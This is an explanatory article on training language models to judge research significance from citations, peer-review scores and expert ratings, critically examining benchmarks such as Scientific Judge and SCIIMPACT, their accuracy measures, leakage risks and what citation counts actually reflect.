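# Learning research significance from citations, peer reviews and expert ratings

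## What is research significance, and what can a model learn it from?

Research significance is how much a question or result matters, as competent people would judge it on reflection. Several research groups now train large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to estimate it from citation counts, peer-review scores, journals' decisions and experts' ratings. They do this largely because language models can produce plausible research ideas much faster than anyone can test them, which means someone has to choose which ideas to test. Research taste is the ability to make that choice well.

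*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) gives an example of such a model. It received the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers that appeared a day apart in January 2025. One described Kimi k1.5, a language model that, by its developers' account, matched OpenAI's o1 on several well-known tests. The other formalised a logic for stating how a system must behave over time, with computer-checked proofs. The model picked the Kimi paper. Before choosing, it wrote that the logic paper was rigorous and valuable, but it gave more weight to the Kimi paper's fashionable topic, benchmark results and comparison with famous systems.

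What makes that answer right? Tong and colleagues marked it correct because the Kimi paper had collected more citations, which is also what their prompt asked about. They define the potential impact of a paper *p* as all the citations one should expect it ever to receive,

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …,

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year *t*, and they define scientific taste as skill in judging and proposing ideas with high impact in this sense. On that definition nothing remains to ask. But a reader who wanted to know which of the two papers matters more has learned only which one other authors cite more, and still needs a reason to think that the two go together.

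### Significance, impact, quality and novelty

Research can have scientific impact, quality or novelty without being significant. Scientific impact is the measurable uptake of a work, usually its citations. Quality is how well the research does what it sets out to do, that is, whether the method is sound and the evidence supports the conclusion. Novelty is how much the work differs from earlier work.

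Before scientists discovered the bacterium that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the cause. Magnus (2008) points out in *Regarding scientific significance* that this question lost its interest once the bacterium was discovered. A careful survey of seasonal cases in a previously unstudied province a year later would have been new and high in quality, but hardly anybody would have needed it.

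Researchers also commonly study important questions with designs that could never answer them. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews and scores, grade soundness separately for this sort of reason. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used those grades to label 1,099 research proposals for methodological viability. These labels measure quality but not whether the questions were worth asking.

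A paper's impact can differ from both its soundness and its importance. In another of Tong and colleagues' examples, the model correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would get more citations than a paper on a tool that extracts structured information from documents. Its reasoning included Google's "brand power" as one of the grounds. A famous brand may well bring a report more citations, but it doesn't make the report sounder or its contents more important.

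### Kitcher's account of significance

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that science aims at significant truth and that significance is "thoroughly context-dependent". A question can matter because people have a practical interest in the answer, such as how to cure a disease. It can also matter because people are curious about, for example, how living things grow or what the past was like. Which parts of nature puzzle them depends partly on human capacities and partly on culture. Narrower questions inherit significance from the broader ones they help to answer, and Kitcher draws these relations as a graph with arrows between questions, claims and techniques. Magnus applies the graph to syphilis. The seasonal question drew its significance from questions about cause and treatment, which drew theirs from a concern with human health. When the bacterium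 was discovered, the arrow to the seasonal question disappeared. The text of the old seasonal studies had not changed, so their significance cannot have been a property of the text alone.

A reviewer of the book in American Scientist disagreed, preferring the physicist Richard Feynman's view that an important problem is one whose solution throws unexpected light on other problems. Significance would then depend on how problems are connected, not on what people care about, and a model might be able to learn it from the literature. Magnus's answer to views of this kind is that helping with further discoveries counts only if those discoveries matter in turn, since a truth that speeds up the cataloguing of trivia is still trivial. This regress has to stop somewhere, and what people care about looks like the natural place. Feynman's remark still describes fruitfulness, which is one source of significance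 and one that citations plausibly track.

If Kitcher is right, every label used to train a model reflects the interests of particular people at a particular time. He says that any measure of the value of knowledge will embody current ideas about what is significant, and that people may judge radically differently in retrospect. People also differ at a single moment. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven researchers in quantum algorithms choose between pairs of research proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. A model that must give one answer for such a pair needs to be told whose judgement to predict.

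### Three signals

Nobody can observe significance directly, so predictors learn from measurable proxies for it. The three in use are citations, peer reviews and expert ratings.

| Signal | Who produces it | When it arrives | How much exists | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Authors of later papers | Gradually, over years | Counts for millions of papers | The finished, public paper |
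| Peer review and editorial verdicts | A few reviewers and an editor | Usually months after submission | Thousands of articles per field; review scores only where venues publish them | The completed manuscript |
| Expert ratings | Researchers whom a study recruits | During the study | From dozens to a few thousand judgements per study | An idea, a proposal or a paper, as the study chooses |

Citations provide more training data than peer reviews or expert ratings. Tong and colleagues drew 720,341 training pairs from a pool of 2.1 million papers without asking anyone to judge them. But citations take time to accumulate, and they also depend on things other than significance, such as an author's fame.

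Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that editors' decisions are better to learn from, because editors judge an article before its outcome is known. They label each article by the standing of the journal that published it, in four tiers from "exceptional" to "limited", and have between 2,094 and 5,593 training examples in each of eight social sciences. A weak article in a leading journal therefore counts as exceptional, so they call the tier a proxy for a field's evaluation and not a measure of true quality. Review scores have the advantage of applying to the individual paper, but few fields publish them. ICLR does, but Fan and colleagues note that quantum research has little comparable data.

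Expert ratings cost the most per label, but they also come closest to the definition of significance, because researchers can ask competent people exactly the question they want answered. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, labelled with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fan and colleagues collected 25 comparisons from each of seven researchers. Gong and colleagues collected more, with 384 ratings from 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 2,530 from 174 junior researchers.

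Of the three signals, only expert ratings can be collected before anyone has carried out the idea. Citations and peer reviews come from people who saw the finished work, and the model usually sees less than they did. Gong and colleagues, for instance, removed the methods and results from every article and kept only the research question and its theoretical framing, so the model has to predict a verdict that editors reached with the results in view. Ho and colleagues reconstruct their proposals from completed submissions. Success on such a test shows that the idea alone carries some information about how the finished work will fare, but the label doesn't distinguish a poor idea from a good one that was badly executed.

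### How the predictors learn

The simplest design predicts a score or a category for one item at a time. Gong and colleagues trained models to assign a research pitch to one of the four tiers by raising the probability of the correct tier. Raw citation counts suit this design less well, because an average paper in a crowded field can get more citations than an excellent one in a small field, and older papers have had longer to collect them. Many models therefore compare two papers from the same field and period and predict which has more citations.

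Comparisons can also yield scores. A standard method gives each item a number *r* and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal numbers give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A reward model is a learned predictor whose score is used to train another model. In a familiar example, people compare pairs of chatbot answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. That last step is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's higher-rewarded outputs more likely.

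RL can be used at two points. Tong and colleagues first use it to train the judge. For each pair of papers, the model writes eight answers with reasoning, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. If six answers are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The update then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair. The reward depends only on the final choice, not on the reasoning, so an argument from brand power gets the same reward as one from scientific merit if both name the more cited paper.

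In the second use, the trained judge is the reward model for a system that writes research ideas. Any gap between the proxy and significance then matters more, because the system can over-optimise the proxy, so that it keeps rising while significance stalls or falls.

Tests of foresight also have to prevent leakage, the use of information that would not have been available when the prediction was supposed to be made. Researchers usually do this by splitting the data by date. Tong and colleagues train on papers up to the end of 2024 and test on papers from 2025, including the Kimi paper. However, their judge is built on a Qwen3 language model released on 30 July 2025, whose original training text could have included six months of discussion of Kimi k1.5. Of the 904 pairs in the 2025 test, 638 date from January to July. Tong and colleagues therefore run a separate check on the 194 pairs from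 September to December, whose papers the Qwen3 model cannot have read. Exposure can be harder to check in commercial models. Gong and colleagues test only on articles that appeared after 30 June 2025, but concede that the makers of these models do not disclose everything they train on.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model picks the item that the label ranks higher. Random guessing scores 50%. The figure depends heavily on which pairs the test includes. Tong and colleagues keep a training pair only if the citation counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count, and for their main test they raise these thresholds to 32 and 50%. In that test, a paper with 100 citations can be paired with one that has 40 but not one that has 80, so the test measures accuracy only on pairs with a clear difference in citations.

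The common measure for a whole list is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for an identical order. With *n* items it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Because the differences are squared, large misplacements lower the correlation more than small ones. For example, if a model ranking five papers swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the correlation is 0.8. If it instead puts the true third paper first and keeps the rest in order, the correlation is 0.7, although the model has 8 of the 10 pairs right in both cases.

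Human judges sometimes agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two reviewers who each accept half of all papers will agree on half of them by chance. If they actually agree on 60%, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Language models also have a defect of their own called position bias. Many favour whichever item comes first, or whichever comes second. To correct for this, the tester can measure swap-consistent accuracy, presenting each pair in both orders and counting it as correct only if the model is right both times. Fan and colleagues call this rule StrictPair. The rule changes what a low score means, as a few imaginary judges illustrate on 100 pairs, half of which have the better paper first.

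| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Swap-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for every answer | 50% | 25% |
| Always answers "A" | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer abstract, where length is unrelated to the label | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60 pairs, flips a coin on the rest | 80% | 70% |
| Knows 60 pairs, answers "A" on the rest | 80% | 60% |

The coin-flipper must guess correctly in both orders, so it scores 25% on average. The judge that always answers "A" is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 0%. The rule in the third row ignores the order of presentation, so it earns 50% even if it has nothing to do with the label. A swap-consistent score in the fifties is therefore weak evidence of judgement.

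The smallest model in Tong and colleagues' comparison scored 5.3% before training, far below the roughly 25% expected from coin flips, and ignorance alone would not explain so low a score. The model probably favoured one position, though answers with no valid letter would also have lowered the score. After training it reached 61.9%. The first 20 points of that gain require no insight into science, since coin flips would achieve them, and any consistent rule, however arbitrary, would have scored about 50%.

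## How well can models predict which papers will be cited?

Before they had language models, researchers forecast citations with formulas fitted to a paper's early citation history. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, assume that a paper gains citations faster the more it already has, because readers find papers through other papers' reference lists. They also assume that it gains them more slowly as it ages. Finally, papers differ in fitness, written λ, which measures how strongly a paper attracts citations compared with its competitors. Let F(t) be the share of the ageing process that a paper has completed by time *t*, rising from 0 at publication towards 1. The citations so far are then

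c(t) = m(e^(λF(t)) − 1),

where *m* is roughly the number of references in an average paper, which they set to 30. As F(t) approaches 1, the total approaches m(e^λ − 1), the paper's lifetime citations.

A paper with λ = 1 therefore ends up with 30 × (2.718 − 1), or about 52 citations, and a paper with λ = 2 with 30 × (7.389 − 1), or about 192. But the λ = 2 paper also has about 52 citations halfway through its ageing, so a count of 52 alone doesn't show whether a paper has nearly stopped being cited or has most of its citations still to come. To tell which, the forecaster has to fit λ and the shape of F(t) to the timing of citations in the paper's first years.

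This can go badly wrong because λ sits in an exponent. Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks replicated the analysis in a 2014 comment in Science. For about 15% of papers, they obtained enormous forecasting errors and implausibly large parameter values, including values of λ above 10. (At λ = 10, the formula gives about 660,000 lifetime citations.) They concluded that the model's forecasts were worse than simply using a paper's early citation count as the estimate. The original team replied that the errors came from overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits the noise in a few data points. They argued that standard methods of restraining extreme estimates would prevent this, and that their model beat the simple approach even without those methods. Either way, the formula needs several years of citations, so it can't be used on a new paper or an idea that hasn't been published.

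### From author records to text

A forecast for a new paper can use only the information available on the day of publication. Researchers first fed hand-picked features, such as the author's reputation and the rank of the journal or conference, into ordinary statistical models, according to *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026). Later systems added the network of co-authors, references and institutions. Researchers also began to use the paper's text, first as word counts and then through SciBERT, a 2019 language model trained on scientific writing. By 2025, Zhao and colleagues were predicting impact with a large language model given only titles and abstracts.

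Predictors that use only a paper's text, without its author or venue, can also score ideas for research that nobody has done yet, because anyone can write a title and abstract in advance. A journal's name is available only after its editors have judged the paper, and an author's record can't distinguish between two ideas by the same author.

Cao and colleagues brought back the older kinds of evidence. They sampled 2 million papers published between 2005 and 2020 from Semantic Scholar, a database of 237 million, and predicted each paper's total citations at the end of each of its first five years. Their system combines the abstract, the citation network around the paper, its field and date, and the internal representations of a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It learns how much weight to give each source for each paper. To limit leakage, they set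 every neighbouring paper's citation count to its value in the year the target paper appeared.

They measure error on the scale log(1 + citations), so predicting 20 citations instead of 10 counts about as much as predicting 200 instead of 100. For test papers from 2005 to 2017, the same period as the training papers, their model's root-mean-square error (roughly the size of a typical miss) averaged 0.710 over the five years. Zhao's model, retrained on the same data, scored 0.790. For papers from 2018 to 2020, which the training set did not include, the errors were 0.786 for their model and 0.844 for Zhao's.

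For papers from the training period, the error at five years was 0.793, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2. If the model forecasts 10 citations, a typical error would mean the paper actually got about 4 or 23. That improves on Zhao's model, which missed by a factor of about 2.4, but the forecasts are still imprecise, especially since the median paper in this set had only 5 citations after five years. The error rose by 12.6% when Cao and colleagues retrained the system without the language model and by 6.6% when they left out the citation network, so both contribute something the rest of the system doesn't.

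To find out what affects the forecasts, they also altered one input at a time for 20 computer science papers. Changing the venue had the largest effect, and changing the authors had a much smaller one. The effects of changing the publication year and of removing or replacing highly cited references varied by model. In a second set of edits, cutting the abstract to its first sentence lowered the five-year forecast by 48 citations, replacing it with generic text lowered it by 59, and shuffling its sentences lowered it by only 1.

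The shuffling result suggests that the forecast depends more on which topics and claims an abstract mentions than on how it argues for them, though a human reader could also make sense of most shuffled abstracts. The venue result is harder to interpret because good venues both select promising papers and bring them attention, and a model trained on past citations learns the combined effect. Someone scoring an idea has no venue to enter anyway. Twenty papers from one field are too few to show how strong these effects are in general.

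### Choosing between two papers

In many recent tests, a model predicts which of two papers has more citations rather than a citation count. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 215,928 pairs across 19 fields, from philosophy to materials science. Of these, 43,309 concern citations, and the rest concern prizes, patents, media attention and the use of code, datasets and models. Both papers in a citation pair come from the same field and year, between 2001 and 2020, and from the field's 100 leading venues. Each has at least 10 citations, and one has at least twice as many as the other. The counts run to mid-2025, so the papers had from about five to more than twenty years to gather citations.

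Zhu and colleagues tested eleven language models without further training and fine-tuned two small ones on examples of the task. The table gives ordinary pairwise accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

| Which of the two has more … | o4-mini | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 68.8% | 63.0% | 69.9% |
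| Awards (won or not) | 77.2% | 68.0% | 83.7% |
| Patent references | 60.4% | 54.9% | 64.0% |
| News and social media mentions | 62.7% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Stars for its code on GitHub | 65.8% | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| Dataset downloads | 58.9% | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| Model downloads | 55.7% | 54.1% | 64.4% |

A model given only titles and abstracts picks the more cited of two papers about 70% of the time, even when that paper has at least twice as many citations as the other. SciBERT, fine-tuned on the same pairs, was right 56.8% of the time. Awards appear much easier to predict, but much of the difference comes from Nobel Prize papers. The fine-tuned models averaged 89.8% on pairs of a Nobel-winning paper and another by the same scientist, and 74.8% on best-paper awards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that committees may be more predictable than whole fields, but they also acknowledge that the models'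 training data probably included text about the Nobel-winning work.

Patent references are among the hardest outcomes in the table to predict. Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026) examined them more closely in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* They gave three language models the titles, abstracts, authors, funding and other details of 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015, and asked them to rate each paper's likely impact on patents. The best results came from asking GPT-5-mini how much patent impact a paper would have ten years after publication. The rank correlation between its scores and actual patent citations was 0.494 for papers classed as pharmacology, but only 0.059 for those classed as business and management.

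The scores worked better for narrowing down a large set of papers. Papers with high scores were 10.6 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to fall in the highest band of patent citations, but they made up only 55.9% of that band. Within the top group, the scores were little help in predicting which papers would do best. Averaging over whole fields raised the rank correlation to 0.895, but a model can achieve that by scoring immunology above history, which leads to fewer patents, even if it can't compare two immunology papers.

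Some of the errors suggest the model responds to how technical a paper sounds. Papers from several sources, such as the Chinese Bulletin of Life Sciences, received high scores but almost no patent citations. Tao and colleagues suspect that technical vocabulary and mentions of applications raised the scores, though they add that countries also use patents differently. Patent citations are also an imperfect label. An essay on Leeuwenhoek's seventeenth-century letter about microscopic life has 10 of them, and Tao and colleagues think patents often cite it as background.

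### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues report higher accuracy for Scientific Judge, the citation judge described in the previous section. They trained it on 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them from physics. The two papers in each pair come from the same subcategory of the preprint server arXiv and have similar dates. The table gives swap-consistent accuracy for the version built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

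| Test | Pairs | Required difference between the two papers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | At least 32 citations and 50% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | At least 12 or 32 citations, depending on the field, and 50% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | One from the top 10% of the year, one from the bottom 10% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
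| Online attention | 599 | At least 96 points and 50% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | At least 24 citations and 75% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On the main test, the commercial model GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without any such training. Tong and colleagues' judge got 11 more of the 1,000 pairs right. They say it surpasses GPT-5.4, but each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the result is better described as a tie. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), and the judge did better in mathematics and physics.

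Training helped every model Tong and colleagues tried, and larger models were more accurate afterwards. In the older Qwen2.5 family, accuracy after training was 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 76.6% at 7 billion and 81.5% at 32 billion. Some of what the models learn carries over between fields. When they trained the 30-billion-parameter model on computer science papers alone, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, though training it on all fields raised that to 81.2%.

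The ICLR result is the highest in the table, and it comes from the easiest comparison. Tong and colleagues first removed the papers whose reviewers were less confident or disagreed more. They then kept only the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of each year and paired papers from one group with papers from the other. The median difference in rating within a pair was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The test leaves out the papers between these extremes, on which a conference spends most of its effort.

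The attention scores come from Altmetric, a company that counts mentions in news, social media, policy documents, patents and blogs. Tong and colleagues take the judge's success on both reviews and online attention as evidence that it has learned something general about scientific value. We would expect such a judge to do well on reviews, but this one did almost as well on online attention, which they acknowledge does not measure quality. A model that had learned what gets a paper noticed could produce both results if reviewers also tend to like such papers. The biology result is another reason to doubt that the judge learned something general, since accuracy was lowest there even though the citation gaps had to be proportionally wider. However, the biology test has only 160 pairs, and the judge got 9 more of them right after training.

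Tong and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether the judge merely picks up signs of a famous author or a popular topic. In the first, they paired 1,082 papers so that both papers in a pair shared a computer science professor as an author, a subcategory and a quarter of publication. In the second, they used 245 pairs with very similar abstracts, as measured by a model that turns text into vectors. Training still raised accuracy in both tests, by 8.3 to 11.8 points for the two Qwen3 models.

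This is good evidence that the judge learned more than who is famous and which broad topics are popular. But the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model gained 19.2 points on the main test, and its gain here is at least seven points lower. Part of what it learned may have been about authors and topics, although the tests also differ in other ways. The controls are also incomplete. Two papers that share a professor can have very different co-authors, and two papers with similar abstracts can differ in whether they mention a currently fashionable method.

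### How the citation gap affects accuracy

All of the judge's citation tests sensibly leave out pairs of papers with similar citation counts. Suppose two papers can each expect 40 citations, and citations arrive independently. The difference between their counts will have a standard deviation of about 9, so one paper will often lead by 5 or 10 through luck alone, and a label based on such a lead is mostly noise. A lead of 32 would almost never arise this way. In reality chance matters more, because early citations bring further ones, as in Wang, Song and Barabási's model.

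But leaving out close calls also raises the score of a model that has not improved. Suppose the logarithm of citations in a field is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a model's predictions are also normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.6 with that logarithm. Standard formulas then give the following accuracies for the same model.

| Pairs included in the test | Pairwise accuracy |
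|---|---|
| All pairs | 70% |
| One paper has at least twice the citations of the other | 77% |
| One paper has at least four times the citations of the other | 84% |
| One paper has less than twice the citations of the other | 56% |

Changing the assumptions changes the exact values but not the direction. A model can be 80–90% accurate on pairs with wide citation gaps and only slightly better than chance on pairs with narrow ones. Tong and colleagues measured accuracy only on pairs with a clear gap, so their results don't show how well the judge does on closer pairs. For 2025 mathematics papers, they lowered the minimum gap from 32 citations to 12, and accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 89.7% on the main test. The drop is small, but they still required one paper to have at least twice as many citations as the other.

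Accuracy may depend considerably on which papers are paired. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which reached 69.9% on citations. The Scientific Judge of the same size reached 77.3%, even on the stricter swap-consistent measure. Both tests require a twofold gap in citations, but Zhu and colleagues also require the less-cited paper to have at least 10 citations and to have appeared in a leading venue, while Tong and colleagues allow it to have no citations. Separating a well-cited paper from a neglected one is probably easier than separating two successful ones. Training could also explain the difference, since Tong and colleagues used many more citation pairs and let the model reason before answering.

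This matters for choosing research because a group that has already discarded its weak ideas has to choose among the good ones, and the expected gaps between those are the smallest.

### What else could inflate the scores?

Position bias can make training appear to improve citation prediction more than it does. Ordinary accuracy gives half credit for a pair that a model gets right in only one order, while swap-consistent accuracy gives none. The untrained 30-billion-parameter model's swap-consistent score of 69.7% is therefore compatible with an ordinary accuracy anywhere from 69.7% to 84.9%, and the trained model's 82.7% with one from 82.7% to 91.4%. These ranges overlap, so training could have made the model more consistent without making it any better at picking the more cited paper. That is unlikely, because the untrained model would have to get at least about 86% of the pairs it didn't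 get right in both orders right in exactly one, but some of the 13-point gain probably comes from consistency.

Leakage is a more serious worry, because most of the test papers are older than the models. A language model trained on thousands of papers that cite a famous result can pick that result without predicting anything. Cao and colleagues argue that memory can't explain their results, because language models asked directly for citation counts did worse than every other method. But a model that can't recall a paper's exact citation count may still recognise the paper as famous. Their careful trimming of the citation network doesn't prevent this kind of leakage, because the language model in their system dates from 2024 and the test papers from 2020 or earlier.

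Zhu and colleagues argue that if models could solve the task from memory, fine-tuning would add little, yet it added a lot. This isn't conclusive either, because fine-tuning might teach a model to use what it already remembers about which papers are famous. Stronger evidence for their view is that accuracy was about the same for papers from the early 2000s as for papers from the late 2010s, since memory should help more with older papers, about which more has been written. They still accept that their benchmark is not a pure test of forecasting, and Tao and colleagues say the same of their own patent study.

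The best way to check whether a model relies on having read about the papers it judges is to test it on papers that appeared after its release. Tong and colleagues tested their judge on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, and it scored 81.4%, compared with 83.4% on pairs from January to July. Before training, the same model scored 69.6% on the later pairs. So the judge's accuracy does not depend much on having read about the papers.

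Accurate prediction may depend on training data that covers the papers' topics, though. The Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, before any of the 2025 papers. The trained version with 32 billion parameters scored 81.5% on the main test, nearly as high as the Qwen3 judge. On papers from 2025 it fell to 73.9%, while the Qwen3 judge, built on a model released in July 2025, stayed at 83.1%. The versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters also fell by more than seven points. A plausible explanation is that the newer model's training data included more about what was popular in 2025. If so, a citation judge goes out of date within a year or so and needs regular retraining. Qwen3 may instead be better with unfamiliar material.

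The training labels may carry some of the same information. Tong and colleagues trained on papers up to the end of 2024, but they appear to have collected the citation counts in December 2025, which their prompt gives as the current date. If so, the labels of 2024 papers included citations from 2025, and the judge could learn which topics researchers were citing in the same year the test papers came out. Someone making a real forecast in January 2025 would not have had that information. The problem is smaller for papers from late 2025, which received most of their citations afterwards.

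Matching papers by subcategory only partly removes the effect of topic, because a single subcategory can include both work on the newest language models and work on methods that few people still use. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are coarse. Favoring papers on popular topics makes sense for forecasting citations, but doing so to judge which question matters more requires a reason to think the popular topic is more important.

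The 2025 labels also rest on short citation windows. Tong and colleagues counted citations up to 22 July 2026, so the papers had between about seven and nineteen months to collect them. Their definition of impact covers a paper's whole life, and they acknowledge that some important papers start slowly. Under Wang, Song and Barabási's formula, a paper with λ = 1 that is 80% of the way through ageing when the counting stops has about 37 citations, while a paper with λ = 2 that is only 20% of the way through has about 15. That gap is wide enough for the 2025 mathematics test. But the fast-ageing paper will eventually have 52 citations and the slow one 192, so Tong and colleagues would mark a judge wrong for picking the paper with the greater lifetime impact.

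## What do citation counts measure besides significance?

Tong and colleagues defend citation labels with an argument from the philosophy of art. Hume held that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Kant described taste as a shared sense through which people consider how others might judge. Tong and colleagues think that researchers reach such a verdict over the years by reusing and extending the work they value, and that citations record it.

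People who cite a paper usually work on related problems, and many have tried to build on it, which its reviewers had no chance to do. There can also be thousands of them, so one person's quirks hardly affect the total. If research significance is what competent people would judge it to be on reflection, so many informed choices look like good evidence of it. *Science of science* (Traag, 2025), a review of citation research, also cites a study in which Teplitskiy and colleagues found that highly cited papers were more likely than others to have intellectually influenced the work that cited them.

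In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), however, Hume relied only on critics with good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works and freedom from prejudice. He thought few critics had all of these qualities, and that whether a given critic had them was a question of fact. Nobody checks whether citers have them. Citers come closest to meeting the condition of practice, since they have at least written a paper in the area. But a student's reference counts as much as a leading expert's, and one chosen for the author's fame counts as much as one chosen after close reading.

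Kant fits the argument less well than Hume, because a citation count tallies what people actually did. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant asks people to compare their judgement with the possible judgements of others more than with the actual ones, and he denies that other people's praise can prove a poem beautiful.

### Why authors cite

The appeal to Hume also assumes that citing a paper is a way of judging it. The sociologist Robert Merton saw references as acknowledgments of the work an author had drawn on, so counting them would measure a paper's influence. Nigel Gilbert argued in 1977 that authors cite to persuade, and choose respected papers that make their own claims look well supported. If Gilbert is right, a famous paper is cited partly because it is famous.

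There is evidence for both motives. Traag describes perfunctory references, which reflect no influence, and negative ones, which criticise the paper they cite. Authors also leave out many works that did influence them. An idea can become so well known that people use it without citing its source, as when economists write about the Nash equilibrium without citing Nash.

*Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* (Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, 2019) reviews several decades of research on what citations reflect. It divides research quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and value to society. It concludes that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but finds no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society.

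Papers that introduce methods have a citation advantage over papers that report findings. Most of the top papers in Nature's 2025 ranking of the most cited papers of the twenty-first century described methods, software or research standards. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the boom in deep learning, came eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. Another of the university's papers in the top 25 shaped standards for health research. Artificial intelligence and new recording techniques are also prominent in The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025).

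Everyone who uses a method has a reason to cite it, whatever question they are studying, whereas a particular finding is relevant only to people interested in it. Methods also stay in use for longer, and Traag reports that references to them tend to be older than other references.

Many of these papers are surely significant. In Kitcher's account, a technique inherits significance from the questions it helps to answer, and a widely used one may help to answer many. But using a method on a trivial question adds as much to its citation count as using it on an important one. The count also doesn't show whether researchers could have managed without the method. If five statistics packages would do the same job and a field settles on one by convention, that package gets thousands of citations that could have gone to any of the other four.

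A model trained on citations learns this preference for methods. In another of Tong and colleagues' examples, their judge compared a paper on an optimisation algorithm with one on generating training data. It chose the algorithm paper, which did get more citations, partly because optimisation algorithms stay useful while data pipelines change often.

### Cumulative advantage and prestige

Hume's critic had to set aside any friendship or enmity towards the author, but citers often can't set aside the attention a paper has already received, because that attention is how they find it. Wang, Song and Barabási's formula assumes that citations bring further citations, an idea that Derek de Solla Price modelled in 1976. Through this process, called cumulative advantage, an early lead due to luck can grow into a large one.

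Cumulative advantage is hard to demonstrate. Suppose one paper attracts 2 citations a year and another attracts 10 because it is more useful. After three years they have 6 and 30, and in the fourth year they gain another 2 and 10. The paper with more citations gains more, as Price's model predicts, but the earlier citations did not cause the later ones. Traag makes this argument in general form and concludes that the usual correlation between past and new citations proves little. He still finds cumulative advantage plausible, because experiments in other settings have shown that success leads to further success and because researchers report finding papers by following reference lists.

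Cases in which publicity varied independently of a paper's merit provide better evidence. The New York Times once went unpublished for three months while its editors kept selecting stories. Phillips and colleagues (1991) used this gap to separate the effect of coverage from the editors' skill at picking good papers, and estimated that coverage increased citations by 73%. Other researchers have tracked identical papers that appeared in more than one journal and found that the version in the more highly cited journal got more citations.

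Stephen Cole found in 1970 that working in a prestigious department also increased the early citations of an author's papers, especially those of lower quality. This larger effect on weaker papers is close to what Hume meant by prejudice.

Gong and colleagues object to citation labels partly because venue prestige and author networks distort them, but they use venue prestige as their own label. Waltman and Traag (2020) offer a better argument for venue labels. If a journal's articles were equally good and their citations differed only by chance, the journal's average citation count would measure an article's quality more accurately than the article's own count. Researchers disagree about how similar in quality a journal's articles are.

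A judge that is given only titles and abstracts is not given the journal or the department. Prestige that is unrelated to the text therefore adds noise to the training labels, and much of this noise averages out over hundreds of thousands of pairs. The judge can still learn to favour prestige where it is evident from the text, for example from a company's product name or an experiment that only a rich laboratory could afford.

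### What normalisation repairs

Raw counts also depend on a paper's field and age. Normalisation corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year:

normalised citations = citations of the paper / average citations of papers from the same field and year.

Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives a mathematics paper with 30 citations a score of 3 if the average is 10, and a biology paper with 60 citations a score of 1.5 if the average is 40. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) found that citation distributions from different fields and years nearly coincide after this division. The scores follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, with a variance of about 1.3. The median paper scores about 0.52 because a few very highly cited papers raise the average. Waltman and colleagues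 later showed that some differences between fields remain. Tong and colleagues remove the same distortions without the division by comparing two papers from the same field and period.

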